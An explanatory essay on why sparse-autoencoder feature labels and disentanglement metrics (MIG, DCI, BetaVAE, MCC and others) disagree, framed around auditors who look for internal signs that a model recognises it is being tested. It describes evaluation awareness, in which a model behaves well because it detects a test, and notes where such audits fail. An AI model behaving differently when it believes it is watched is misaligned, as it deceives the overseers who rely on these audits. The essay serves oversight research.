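# Disagreement between metrics of representation quality, and what it means for auditing the internals of AI models

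## What a feature label claims and which scores test it

Interpretability research studies what happens inside neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A common approach is to break the numbers inside a network into units, attach a short written description to each unit, and score how good the units and descriptions are. Different kinds of score often disagree about the same unit. This disagreement matters because AI companies now consult such units when they audit a model for dangerous or deceptive behaviour.

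Auditors worry that a model may behave well in a test because it recognises the test. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, reports significant rates of this "evaluation awareness" in its model Mythos 5, and adds that the model does not always put it into words. When the transcript shows no sign of it, an auditor would like a signal from inside the network, such as a unit labelled "the model thinks it is being tested". This is realistic, since *Selectively reducing eval awareness and murder in Gemma 3* describes units of this kind in an open model from Google, and *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* does so for Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. It is harder to establish that a unit deserves such a label.

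### Activations, neurons and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A series of layers transforms these lists, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The numbers computed at one layer for one input are called activations. We can picture them as a point in a space with one dimension for each entry in the list, often thousands.

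The neuron, a single entry in the list, is the obvious unit to study but can be hard to label, because one neuron may be strongly active on unrelated things, such as dates and legal citations. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A concept here is a category that people use, such as "past tense" or "being tested". A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at exact right angles to each other, but for many more at nearly right angles. A network can therefore give each concept its own direction, with a little interference between them, and each neuron then takes part in many of those directions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that superposition is still a hypothesis,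 since polysemantic neurons can also arise when concepts do not outnumber neurons.

If concepts lie along directions rather than single neurons, researchers need a way to find those directions. They call a unit or direction in the activations a feature when they treat it as one piece of information. Barez and colleagues use the word only if the feature's activation predicts a concept and also influences what the model does about that concept. That is a sensible ideal, but it makes a causal link part of the definition, and an auditor would have to prove that link. People who work with sparse autoencoders use the word more loosely, for every unit the method produces, good or bad.

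### How a sparse autoencoder produces features

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It has two parts. The encoder takes the activations *x*, a list of *d* numbers, and computes a longer list *z* with one entry per feature:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

Here *E* is a table of learned weights, *b* is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. A feature is active on an input when its entry in *z* is above zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations from *z*:

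x̂ = Dz + c

Each column of *D* is one feature's direction in the space of activations, and the feature's entry in *z* sets how much of that direction goes into the sum. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following quantity small, on average, over a large body of text:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with feature activity and is weighted by λ. A high λ leaves few features active and makes the reconstruction less accurate.

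Penalizing the number of active features would be more direct, but that count does not respond to small changes in the weights, so it provides no slope for training to follow. The sum does provide a slope, but the SAE could lower it without switching any features off, by shrinking all the entries of *z* and lengthening the columns of *D* to compensate. Designers prevent this by fixing the length of each column at one. Even so, the penalty weakens features that are plainly present. Some newer designs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *k* largest entries for each input.

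An SAE reaches a low loss by reconstructing activations from few active features. Neither term in the formula measures whether those features match categories that people would recognise, so researchers have to check that afterwards.

### How a feature gets its label

A trained SAE produces unlabelled directions, sometimes millions of them, which is too many to inspect by hand, so researchers have a language model write the labels. OpenAI popularised this method in 2023, before SAEs were common. Its paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to write and score a description of every neuron in an older model, GPT-2.

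Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a version for SAEs. They run the model over ten million tokens of text and record where each feature is active. For each feature, they pick 40 short passages that activate it, mark the active tokens, and note how strong the activity is. A language model reads these passages and writes a label of about a sentence describing what they have in common. A second language model receives the label and other passages, and predicts which of those passages activate the feature. The label score, also called an autointerpretability score, measures how good these predictions are.

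A feature's label depends on the passages used to write it. Paulo and colleagues warn that using only the passages that activate the feature most strongly tends to produce a specific label that misses the weaker activity, while using passages from the whole range of activation strengths can produce a label too vague to be useful.

The model that writes the label is given only text that goes into the network, not the feature's effects further on. OpenAI conceded this about its own labels, using the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might keep count of sentences, and the label "full stops" would fit both. Paulo and colleagues also discuss what they call output features, which are easier to describe by the words they cause the model to produce than by any pattern in the input.

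### Five claims in one label

The label "the model thinks it is being tested" goes beyond its evidence because it describes a state of the network, while the language models that wrote and scored it judged only whether passages look like tests. Leaving that gap aside, an auditor who takes the label at face value accepts five claims at once.

One claim a feature label makes is that the feature is active only when the concept is present. If the feature is also active while the model helps a student with ordinary homework, an auditor who treats its activity as a sign of suspicion will raise false alarms.

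A label also suggests that the feature is active whenever the concept is present. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, point out that activating examples show what a feature responds to but not what it misses. In their example, a feature for harmful requests may reveal how the model handles harm in general if it covers all such requests, but only how the model handles a few of them if it covers an arbitrary few. A feature's sensitivity, or recall, is the share of inputs containing the concept on which the feature is active. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, interpret a label as the claim that a unit is active on "all and only" the inputs it describes. It is useful to consider "all" and "only" separately because a unit can meet either condition without meeting the other.

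A label can also claim that the feature carries no other concept, which is different from claiming that the feature is active only when the concept is present. Suppose a feature is active on every test and nowhere else, but much more strongly on tests about AI safety than on tests of arithmetic. Its strength then carries a second concept, even though its on-and-off pattern fits the label perfectly. This kind of confusion is easy to imagine in practice. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, a series of notes on an online forum, the evaluation-related features that Anthropic examined in Claude Sonnet 4.5 included one for "AI safety".

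The remaining two claims are causal. The first is that the model uses the feature, so that what it writes depends on it. Auditors usually assume this, but Huang and colleagues distinguish the concepts a network encodes from those it uses, and a network can hold a lot of information that later layers don't use. The second is that changing the feature changes only the labelled concept. An auditor relies on this when switching off a model's suspicion that it is being tested to see how it then behaves. If suppressing the feature also makes the model less careful in general, worse behaviour afterwards is only weak evidence that the model had been behaving well because it suspected a test.

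Researchers check these causal claims with three tools. One is a probe, a small classifier they train to predict a concept from activations. High accuracy on new examples shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

Ablation removes a feature's contribution from the activations while the model runs. If the output then changes as the label predicts, the model was relying on the feature.

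In steering, the experimenter adds to a feature or amplifies it while the model runs, then compares the new output with the usual one. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) change the activations *x* to *x* + *αmv*, where *v* is the feature's direction, *m* is a typical scale such as the feature's highest observed activity, and *α* is the strength the experimenter chooses.

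Ablation and steering are together called interventions. The table matches each claim to the family of scores that tests it most directly.

| Claim contained in the label | Scores that test it |
|---|---|
| The feature is active only when the concept is present | Label scores |
| The feature is active whenever the concept is present | Sensitivity tests |
| The feature carries no other concept | Disentanglement scores |
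| The model uses the feature | Probes and ablation |
| Changing the feature changes only that concept | Steering |

Disentanglement means that each feature carries one concept and, in stricter versions, that each concept sits in one feature. Scores for it compare features with factors, the known variables that generated the data. Probes and ablation share a row because they address two parts of the same question. A probe can show that information is available, and ablation can show that removing it makes a difference. Steering belongs in the table only when the experimenter also records what else changed, a quantity called steering selectivity.

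Label scores test "only when", even though the scorer also sees passages on which the feature is inactive, because researchers usually draw those passages at random, as Huang and colleagues argue. If one passage in ten thousand reads like a test, a sample of five random passages will include one about once in two thousand attempts. A feature that fails to activate on most such passages therefore loses almost nothing on its label score.

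### Why two scores can conflict

Suppose an auditor collects 1,000 passages, of which 100 read like tests. The feature is active on 20 of those 100 and on one of the other 900. Of the 21 passages on which it is active, 20, or 95%, read like tests. Its sensitivity is only 20%, because sensitivity is measured over all 100 passages that read like tests, and the feature misses 80 of them.

Which number matters depends on how the label is used. Activity on a particular passage is strong evidence that the passage is a test. Inactivity is almost no evidence that it isn't, because 80 of the 979 passages on which the feature is inactive are tests, so inactivity lowers the chance of a test only from 10% to about 8%. An auditor would be wrong to conclude from inactivity that the model detected no sign of a test, and no label score could reveal that mistake.

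Scores can also disagree without either being wrong because their designers want different things from a feature. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a framework for testing labels, allows a feature to encode several unrelated topics as long as its description covers them all. A feature for dates and legal citations, with exactly that label, could do well by this standard but would get a lower disentanglement score for mixing two concepts.

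When an assumption fails, however, at least one score no longer measures what it is supposed to. Puri and colleagues list four assumptions behind their framework, which they say "will not always hold": a concept is either present or absent, it is rare in ordinary text, the feature is much more active when it is present, and changing the feature changes the output predictably. One of their measures has a language model write passages that fit the label, then compares the feature's activity on them with its activity on passages from a natural dataset. If an auditor took the comparison passages from evaluation transcripts, nearly all of them would be tests, like the generated ones. The feature would be active on both sets, and the score would fall sharply even though nothing was wrong with the label.

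A more basic assumption is that there are true features to recover. This is the problem of identifiability, or whether the data and the assumptions determine the true factors, up to harmless changes such as reordering and rescaling. Barez and colleagues explain that when the directions in a dictionary are far from perpendicular, several different sparse combinations can produce the same activations. Two SAEs might then reconstruct the activations equally well from different features. If a score used one set of features as the correct answer, the other set would score lower for no good reason.

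Measurement noise is the third source of conflict. A scorer that is right 80% of the time in the long run will mostly score between 70% and 90% on sets of twenty passages, so two equally good features can easily end up twenty points apart. Selecting features from a large pool makes this worse. If an auditor searches 10,000 features for one related to tests, and each unrelated feature has a 1% chance of looking related, about 100 will look related by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) objects that none of the usual ways of validating features, including label scores and interventions, controls the share of false discoveries among the features that researchers report. It helps to compare scores with a null baseline, which is the score that a metric gives to a feature known to carry no relevant information.

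Noise and failures of identifiability can overlap. SAE training starts from random numbers, and different starts can yield different dictionaries. This variation looks like noise, but if several dictionaries fit the activations equally well, it is also a failure of identifiability, and collecting more text may not resolve it.

Still, the three kinds of conflict call for different responses. Noise shrinks with more passages, more training runs or a better scorer, and averaging repeated measurements of the same thing is the right way to handle it. Repeating a measurement doesn't fix a broken assumption, so the auditor has to check the assumption or pick a score that doesn't depend on it. Conflicts between scores for different claims remain even with perfect measurement, and averaging those scores is misleading. In the example above, the mean of 95% and 20% is about 58%, which describes neither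 how far to trust the feature when it is active nor how much it misses.

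## Disentanglement scores and how they rank the same models differently

Researchers use about half a dozen disentanglement scores to test whether each feature carries one concept, and two of these scores can rank the same models in opposite orders.

These scores require known factors, so most of the research uses artificial pictures. In dSprites, a standard dataset, each picture shows one simple shape, and five factors determine it: shape, scale, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position. The models are mostly variational autoencoders, or VAEs. A VAE compresses each picture into a short list of numbers, often ten, and rebuilds the picture from them. Training also penalizes the network when the numbers deviate from a simple distribution in which they are independent, in the hope that each number will represent one factor. A common variant, the β-VAE, multiplies this penalty by a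 weight, β. Each number in the list, called a code, is a feature in the sense used so far.

### Scores that hold one factor fixed

If every picture in a batch has the same scale, a code that represents scale should stay constant while other codes vary. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores, which share their names with two kinds of VAE, both rely on this idea.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, computed the BetaVAE score as follows. They picked a factor, fixed it at a random value, and drew two batches of 64 pictures that shared this value and varied in everything else. They paired the pictures across the batches and, for each code, averaged the absolute difference over the 64 pairs. This gave a list with one average per code, which is small for codes that hold the fixed factor. They made 10,000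 such lists and trained a linear classifier to predict from a list which factor they had fixed. The score is the classifier's accuracy on 5,000 new lists.

The BetaVAE classifier takes all the codes as input, so it can succeed even when no single code represents the factor. In *Measuring Disentanglement* (2022), Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues built a representation in which every code was an equal mixture of two factors. Its BetaVAE score was still perfect, because each factor affected its own pair of codes and the classifier only had to find the pair that changed least.

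The FactorVAE score gives the classifier much less information. The researcher again fixes one factor across a batch, but now computes each code's variance within the batch, divides it by that code's variance over the whole dataset, and records only which code has the lowest result. The classifier then assigns each code the factor that the researcher had most often fixed when that code came out lowest. The score is the share of new batches for which this assignment gives the right factor. With *K* factors, guessing gives an accuracy of 1/*K* on both scores, so a raw score of 20% on dSprites, which has five factors, is no better than chance.

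### The mutual information gap

In *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) used mutual information to build a score that needs no classifier. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The ratio *I*(*c*; *v*)/*H*(*v*) divides the mutual information between a code *c* and a factor *v* by the uncertainty about the factor before the code is known. It runs from 0, when the code is uninformative, to 1, when the code determines the factor completely.

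The mutual information gap, or MIG, compares the most informative code for each factor with the runner-up:

MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(best code; vₖ) − I(second-best code; vₖ)] / H(vₖ)

The sum runs over the *K* factors. Chen and colleagues subtract the second-highest value partly because, if the codes are rotated relative to the factors, several codes will each hold some information about the same factor, and the gap will be small. They also think that once one code reliably holds a factor, no other code needs to. Rotation is a clear failure of disentanglement, but requiring a single code per factor is an additional demand, and much of the later disagreement comes from it.

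### Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness

DCI reports three numbers, for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. The researcher trains a model to predict each factor from all the codes, then extracts a table of importances from it, in which *Rᵢⱼ* is how much the prediction of factor *i* relies on code *j*. Locatello and colleagues used boosted decision trees for this step. Other options are random forests and lasso, a form of linear regression that pushes unneeded weights to zero.

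The disentanglement score asks how code *j* divides its importance among the *K* factors:

Dⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ pᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ, where pᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / (R₁ⱼ + … + Rₖⱼ), with *k* = *K*

The logarithm has base *K*, and a term with *p* = 0 counts as zero. A code's score therefore ranges from 0, if it matters equally for all factors, to 1, if it matters for only one. The overall score is an average over codes, weighted by each code's share of the total importance, so unused codes hardly count.

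Completeness applies the same formula to factor *i* and its *m* codes:

Cᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ qᵢⱼ log qᵢⱼ, where qᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / (Rᵢ₁ + … + Rᵢₘ)

Here the logarithm has base *m*, and the overall score is the unweighted average over factors. A factor scores 1 if only one code contributes to predicting it.

Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions themselves, much like probe accuracy. For factors scaled to run from 0 to 1, Carbonneau and colleagues report it as 1 − 6 × (mean squared error). The 6 makes random guessing score 0 on average, because the mean squared difference between two independent, uniformly distributed random numbers in that range is 1/6.

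### A worked example with a duplicated factor

Suppose the data have two factors, shape and size, and the model has three codes. Code 1 holds shape, and codes 2 and 3 are identical copies of size. If the predictor relies on both copies equally, the importances are:

| | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Size | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Every column has a single non-zero entry, so the disentanglement score is 1.0. Completeness is calculated from the rows. Shape scores 1 and size scores 1 + 2 × (0.5 × log₃ 0.5) = 1 − log₃ 2, or about 0.37, so the mean is about 0.68. For MIG, shape has a gap of 1, but size has a gap of 0 because its two copies are equally informative, so the mean is 0.5.

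Suppose instead that there are two shapes and two sizes, and that code 1 takes a different value from 0 to 3 for each combination. Changing the shape moves code 1 by 2, and changing the size moves it by 1. Codes 2 and 3 never change. Code 1 is the only code that carries information about either factor, so MIG and completeness are both perfect. But code 1 mixes the two factors, so its disentanglement is 0.

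| Score | Size held in two codes | Shape and size in one code | Property it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE | 1.0 | Nearly 1.0 | All the codes together reveal which factor is fixed |
| FactorVAE | 1.0 | 0.5 (chance) | The steadiest code reveals which factor is fixed |
| MIG | 0.5 | 1.0 | One code knows far more about each factor than any other |
| DCI disentanglement | 1.0 | 0 | Each code serves one factor |
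| DCI completeness | 0.68 | 1.0 | Each factor sits in one code |
| DCI informativeness | Perfect | Perfect | The codes contain the factors |

The BetaVAE score stays high in the merged case because code 1 moves by different amounts when shape and size vary, and a classifier can learn the difference.

All these numbers are correct, but which ones matter depends on how an auditor uses a label. With duplicated codes, an auditor can correctly read size from code 2, but ablating code 2 will not remove size from the model because code 3 still holds it. With the merged code, ablation removes shape along with size, and a high MIG does not rule this out.

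The example also assumes that the predictor relies equally on each copy of a factor, which not all predictors do. Carbonneau and colleagues tested a representation with four factors and two copies of each. Completeness was 0.7 with a random forest but 1.0 with lasso, which uses one copy and discards the other. DCI disentanglement was 1.0 with both predictors. MIG was 0.0, lower than in the example above, because every factor had a copy. When they tested two factors with four copies of each, the random forest's completeness fell to 0.4, but MIG was still 0.0. MIG uses only the top two codes for each factor, so it doesn't measure how widely a factor is spread.

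Sometimes it makes sense to spread a factor over several codes. An angle stored as one number jumps from 360 degrees back to 0, but its sine and cosine change smoothly. Carbonneau and colleagues used those two codes for each angle and again got a MIG of 0.0, but a DCI disentanglement of 1.0 with a random forest. They argue that disentanglement matters more in practice than completeness, partly because many useful concepts, such as a speaker's identity, can't naturally be expressed as one number. I think this also applies to language model features, because few concepts that interest an auditor are as simple as the size of a square.

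### When the scores were compared on trained models

In 2018, Chen and colleagues trained 200 β-VAEs with different values of β and different random starting weights, and ranked them by BetaVAE score and by MIG. The two rankings mostly agreed about the best models but disagreed about the lower-ranked ones. The most "controversial" model had a better BetaVAE score than 75% of the models but a better MIG than only 26%.

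Chen and colleagues inspected that model and found that only scale had its own code. The position codes did not line up with the horizontal and vertical factors, and two codes both rotated the shape, in opposite directions. They concluded that the BetaVAE score was inflated. The position codes support this conclusion, since mixing two factors is a fault under any definition of disentanglement. The rotation codes are weaker evidence, because a mirrored copy is redundant but still carries only rotation. Chen and colleagues also designed MIG, and they chose this model because its scores conflicted, although they report that many models with similar scores behaved the same way.

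Even the BetaVAE score alone can rank the same models differently when its batch size changes. Chen and colleagues recomputed it for 20 trained VAEs, varying how many pairs of pictures they averaged in each batch. Larger batches raised the accuracy, narrowed the gaps between models and changed their order.

On dSprites, MIG lowers a model's score for failing at something impossible. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, so no code can recover its exact rotation. The best models of Chen and colleagues scored only 0.53 and 0.50, though models near 0.5 looked well separated to the eye. In the worked example, a score of 0.5 meant that one of the two factors had no gap at all. A single average can't distinguish these cases, which is a good reason to report each factor separately, as Carbonneau and colleagues recommend.

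Locatello and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in 2019. They trained 12,600 models: six kinds of VAE at six penalty strengths on seven datasets, with 50 random starts for each combination. They also proved that unlabelled data alone cannot identify the true factors without further assumptions, but their comparison of scores does not depend on that theorem. For every pair of scores, they computed the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two scores put the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated, and −1 when they are reversed.

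Five of their six scores correlated positively with each other, strongly on dSprites and two of its variants and mildly on the other four datasets. BetaVAE agreed especially well with FactorVAE, and MIG with DCI disentanglement. The exception was Modularity, which compares a code's mutual information with its main factor to its mutual information with the other factors. This is odd because Modularity is supposed to measure the same property as DCI disentanglement. Tests by Carbonneau and colleagues suggest an explanation. Modularity gives unused codes as much weight as useful ones, and it divides by each code's largest mutual information, so a code containing only noise can score well.

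A positive correlation may still be too weak to choose a model by. Locatello and colleagues tested this by using one score on one dataset to pick the best combination of method and penalty strength, then comparing a model trained that way from a new random start with a model chosen at random. They counted how often the picked model did at least as well, over 10,000 trials:

| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
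|---|---|---|
| Judged by the same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Judged by a different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Random choice would give about 50%, so switching to another score lowered the success rate almost as much as switching to another dataset. Some of that drop must come from Modularity, but the result is hard to reconcile with the view that the scores are interchangeable.

### Why agreement depends on the models compared

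The agreement between MIG and DCI disentanglement is surprising after the worked example, in which MIG gave the two representations 0.5 and 1.0 and DCI disentanglement gave them 1.0 and 0. Locatello (2021), in *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, later found real models that the two metrics also rank in opposite orders. Two VAEs trained on Shapes3D, a dataset of coloured objects in a room, looked about equally disentangled. One had a MIG of 0.66 and a DCI disentanglement of 0.77, and the other had 0.33 and 0.94.

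Locatello's explanation is that MIG measures completeness rather than disentanglement. Both properties are high when each factor has exactly one code and each code one factor, and both are low when every factor is spread across every code. They differ only when one factor is spread over several clean codes, or several factors share one code. The trained VAEs seemed to learn mostly the patterns on which the scores agree. If so, the correlation found in 2019 is partly specific to small VAEs, and there is no reason to expect it in other kinds of model.

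Carbonneau and colleagues found much less agreement when they varied the models more. They trained β-VAEs at six values of β and six sizes, from 2 codes to 64, on two datasets of photographed or rendered objects. They ranked the 36 resulting models by each score and compared the rankings with the Kendall correlation, which counts how many pairs of models two scores put in the same order. Many of the correlations were weak and some were negative. Two researchers tuning the same model would have chosen different settings if they used different scores, even scores designed to measure the same property. Locatello and colleagues had used ten codes throughout, so their study could not have revealed disagreement that comes from size.

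*An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* (2022) tested a much larger difference in size, comparing VAEs that had ten codes with BYOL, which had 1,000. BYOL learns through a form of contrastive training that makes the codes for two altered copies of the same picture similar. On SmallNORB, a dataset of toy objects, the scores were consistent for the VAEs but not for BYOL. BYOL ranked high relative to the VAEs on the BetaVAE, FactorVAE and DCI scores, but low on MIG and on SAP, a score that takes the gap between the two codes that best predict each factor.

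The paper attributes this split to how the scores work. A classifier with 1,000 codes has many more chances to find one that happens to track a factor. An untrained, randomly initialized model with 1,000 codes had a FactorVAE score of 61.4% on dSprites, close to many trained VAEs and far above the 20% expected from guessing among five factors. The decision trees used for DCI tend to rely on few codes, which makes a large representation look more disentangled than it is. Gap scores are biased the other way, because with 1,000 codes a second code is more likely to track a factor almost as well as the best one.

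To avoid these effects, the paper proposes a score called MED, which puts mutual information into DCI's disentanglement formula. On SmallNORB, BYOL scored 7.7 out of 100, while most of the VAEs scored about 25. This doesn't settle which of the older scores was right, because MED has its own definition of disentanglement. The result also depends on whether the whole representation is scored or only part of it. When the researchers kept only the two cleanest codes per factor on dSprites, BYOL's score rose from 31.3 to 53.7, well above the 32.6 of a full ten-code β-VAE, so its tangled representation did contain a clean part.

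The large case is the one that applies to auditors, because their SAEs have thousands or millions of features. An auditor usually cares about a few of those features, not the whole dictionary, so a poor overall score is not necessarily evidence against a particular label. Before treating a good score as evidence for the label, an auditor needs to compare it with the score of an untrained model of the same size.

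### How far a shared definition goes

These scores may conflict because they define disentanglement differently, while scores that share a definition still agree. A test in Locatello's thesis supports this explanation. MIG, SAP and DCI first estimate a table of how strongly each code relates to each factor, then reduce the table to one number. Locatello gave the same table to each second stage. MIG, SAP and DCI completeness, which measure the same property, then correlated strongly with each other and less strongly with DCI disentanglement, which measures a different one.

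The agreement weakened when the table changed. Locatello estimated the table with boosted trees, mutual information and a support vector machine, and the same second stage often ranked the models differently depending on which was used. The methods also gave different results for which factors a given model had mixed up. For one model, these were object colour and size according to the trees, but viewing angle and wall colour according to mutual information. When the metrics were used in their usual forms, MIG correlated better with DCI disentanglement than with SAP, even though it shares its definition of disentanglement with SAP and not with DCI. Locatello therefore recommends using DCI's second stage with both trees and mutual information, to show when a result depends on how the table was estimated.

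The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores also share a definition, and they were one of the two pairs that agreed on trained VAEs in 2019. Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *Enriching Disentanglement*, compared them on representations built by hand. One was a rotation, which keeps all the information but spreads the factors across the codes. It scored 0.96 on BetaVAE but only 0.34 on FactorVAE, which is about what a representation that never changes scored on FactorVAE. It also scored 0.17 on MIG and 0.40 on DCI disentanglement. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores therefore disagreed on a simple case of entanglement, the fault they are meant to detect.

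Zhang and Sugiyama also show that metrics can disagree even when the definition of disentanglement is exact. They start from a logical statement of disentanglement, that each code depends only on its own factor, and turn it into several measures of how far a representation departs from it. They prove that these measures give a perfect score to exactly the same representations. The measures differ only in how they combine errors, with some using the largest error and others an average.

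Two measures that share a definition of disentanglement can still rank the same representations in opposite orders. Zhang and Sugiyama scored a random representation and an entangled one labelled "duplicate", with 1 as the perfect score. The measure based on variance, which averages over errors, gave 0.78 to the random representation and 0.67 to the duplicate. The measure based on the smallest sphere enclosing the codes, which depends on the extremes, gave them 0.22 and 0.24, a small difference in the opposite direction. A shared definition guarantees that measures agree about perfect representations, but the trained models in these studies were not perfect.

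## The assumptions built into disentanglement scores

Disentanglement scores rest on the assumptions that there is one correct set of factors to find and that a model which finds them will score well. Both can fail. Several sets of factors may fit the data equally well, and some popular scores reward a mixed representation or penalize a clean one when the factors are correlated or the number of features is wrong.

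### Three grades of identifiability

Identifiability theorems guarantee recovery of the true factors only up to some harmless change, and they differ in which changes count as harmless. Here, z₁, …, z_d are the true factors and ẑ₁, ẑ₂, … are the learned features.

The strictest guarantee is identifiability up to reordering and rescaling, ẑⱼ = aⱼz_π(j), where π reorders the factors and aⱼ is a non-zero number. Each feature ẑⱼ is then a single factor in different units, like a length in feet instead of metres.

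A looser guarantee allows each factor to be transformed by its own invertible nonlinear function, ẑⱼ = gⱼ(z_π(j)). Each feature still depends on a single factor, but its scale may be nonlinear, as the decibel scale is for sound power.

Identifiability up to an invertible linear mix, ẑ = Az, is looser in another way, because every feature may blend all the factors, and recovering them requires knowing the table of weights *A*. *Challenges in Explaining Representational Similarity Through Identifiability* describes this kind of guarantee for many models that predict an output from an input. If two such models assign equal likelihood to sufficiently diverse data, their representations are equal up to a linear transformation. Trained models rarely have exactly equal likelihood, so the guarantee holds only roughly.

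Labeling a single feature with a concept requires one of the guarantees that keep factors separate. If the factors are linearly mixed, the concept is still present in the activations, but it may not correspond to any single feature.

### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the factors

Locatello and colleagues proved an impossibility theorem alongside their comparison of scores. It shows that if z is a set of two or more independent factors whose joint distribution has a density, then infinitely many invertible functions *f* give *f*(z) exactly the same distribution as z, even though every output of *f* depends on every factor.

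Two Gaussian factors are enough to show how this works. Suppose a program draws rectangles from two independent standard Gaussian numbers, z₁ for width and z₂ for height, both on a logarithmic scale so that negative values make sense. Now rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2,  v = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

Here *u* is the rectangle's overall size and *v* is its height relative to its width. Both have variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent. So *u* and *v* have the same joint distribution as z₁ and z₂.

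A second program could draw *u* and *v* first, convert them back to width and height, and produce the same rectangles equally often. No collection of rectangles, however large, would reveal which program made it. A model with one feature for width and one for height is perfectly disentangled if the first program made the rectangles and completely mixed if the second did. Size and tallness are also familiar concepts, so asking which pair people would recognise doesn't help much.

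The proof extends this to other distributions by converting each factor to a Gaussian through its cumulative probabilities, rotating the result, and reversing the conversion. The theorem covers only independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones.

The theorem does not rule out success on data with helpful structure. SAEs, for instance, rely on the assumption that concepts are sparse and add up linearly. Suppose two independent factors are each non-zero on 10% of inputs. After a 45-degree rotation, both features are non-zero whenever either factor is, which is on 19% of inputs. A sparsity penalty would therefore be lower for the original factors. Whether an SAE finds the right features in a language model depends on whether the model's concepts are sparse, which the reconstruction error can't confirm.

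### The mean correlation coefficient and R²

Researchers who study identifiability mostly use two scores that the previous section did not cover. The mean correlation coefficient, or MCC, gives each factor its own partner feature and averages the correlations:

MCC = (1/d) max over π of Σᵢ |corr(zᵢ, ẑ_π(i))|

The maximum means the score uses the pairing with the highest total. The correlation can be Pearson's, which measures how well a straight line fits, or Spearman's, which compares only ranks.

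R² measures how well all the features together predict a factor, usually through a linear fit:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the prediction)/(variance of the factor)

The researcher averages it over the factors. The table gives both scores for two independent standard Gaussian factors, with enough samples to make noise negligible.

| Features | MCC (Pearson) | MCC (Spearman) | Linear R² |
|---|---|---|---|
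| The factors in other units | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The cube of each factor | 0.77 | 1 | 0.60 |
| The factors rotated by 45 degrees | 0.71 | 0.69 | 1 |

The scores therefore differ in which changes to a representation lower them. Linear R² is unaffected by any invertible linear mixing of the factors but falls when a factor's scale is stretched nonlinearly. Spearman's MCC falls when factors are mixed but is unaffected by stretching that preserves order. The rotation mixes two factors as thoroughly as possible and still has an MCC of 0.71, so an MCC of 0.7 is weaker evidence of disentanglement than it may seem.

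Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested when such scores can be trusted. They reviewed 62 papers on identifiable representations from 2020 to 2025 and found that 25 relied on MCC, nine on R² and two on DCI. They then defined factors and features by formula, so that they knew the right verdict in advance, and varied one condition at a time. By their criteria, a score should be unaffected by correlation between the factors, change when an informative factor is missing, be unaffected by surplus features, and be near zero for noise. None of the scores they tested met all four criteria.

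### Correlated factors

In the first test, every pair of Gaussian factors has the same correlation, ρ. The features are either rescaled copies of the factors or a linear mix of them. Only ρ changes, so a score that measures the features alone should stay constant.

MCC does not, and two factors show why. Let the features be ẑ₁ = z₁ + εz₂ and ẑ₂ = εz₁ + z₂, with ε between 0 and 1. The factors have variance 1 and covariance ρ. The covariance of z₁ with ẑ₁ is then 1 + ερ, the variance of ẑ₁ is 1 + ε² + 2ερ, and the correlation is

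corr(z₁, ẑ₁) = (1 + ερ)/√(1 + ε² + 2ερ)

By symmetry, z₂ and ẑ₂ have the same correlation, so this is also the MCC. As ρ approaches 1, the numerator and denominator both approach 1 + ε, so MCC tends to 1. With ε fixed at 0.5, the features are equally mixed whatever the value of ρ, but MCC rises from 0.89 for uncorrelated factors to 0.94 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.99 at ρ = 0.9.

Joshi and colleagues state that MCC also tends to 1 when the factors have a strong negative correlation. That is true of this example, but not of another they work through, in which both features equal z₁ + z₂. There, the correlation of each factor with its feature is √((1 + ρ)/2). This rises from 0.71 to 1 as ρ goes from 0 to 1, but falls to 0 as ρ approaches −1, because the two factors cancel.

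Two factors correlated at 0.99 are almost the same factor, so mixing them does little harm as long as new data resembles the test data. But suppose an auditor's passages about AI safety are nearly all tests. A feature that mixes the two concepts would get an excellent MCC for "test", but would raise false alarms on ordinary conversations about AI safety.

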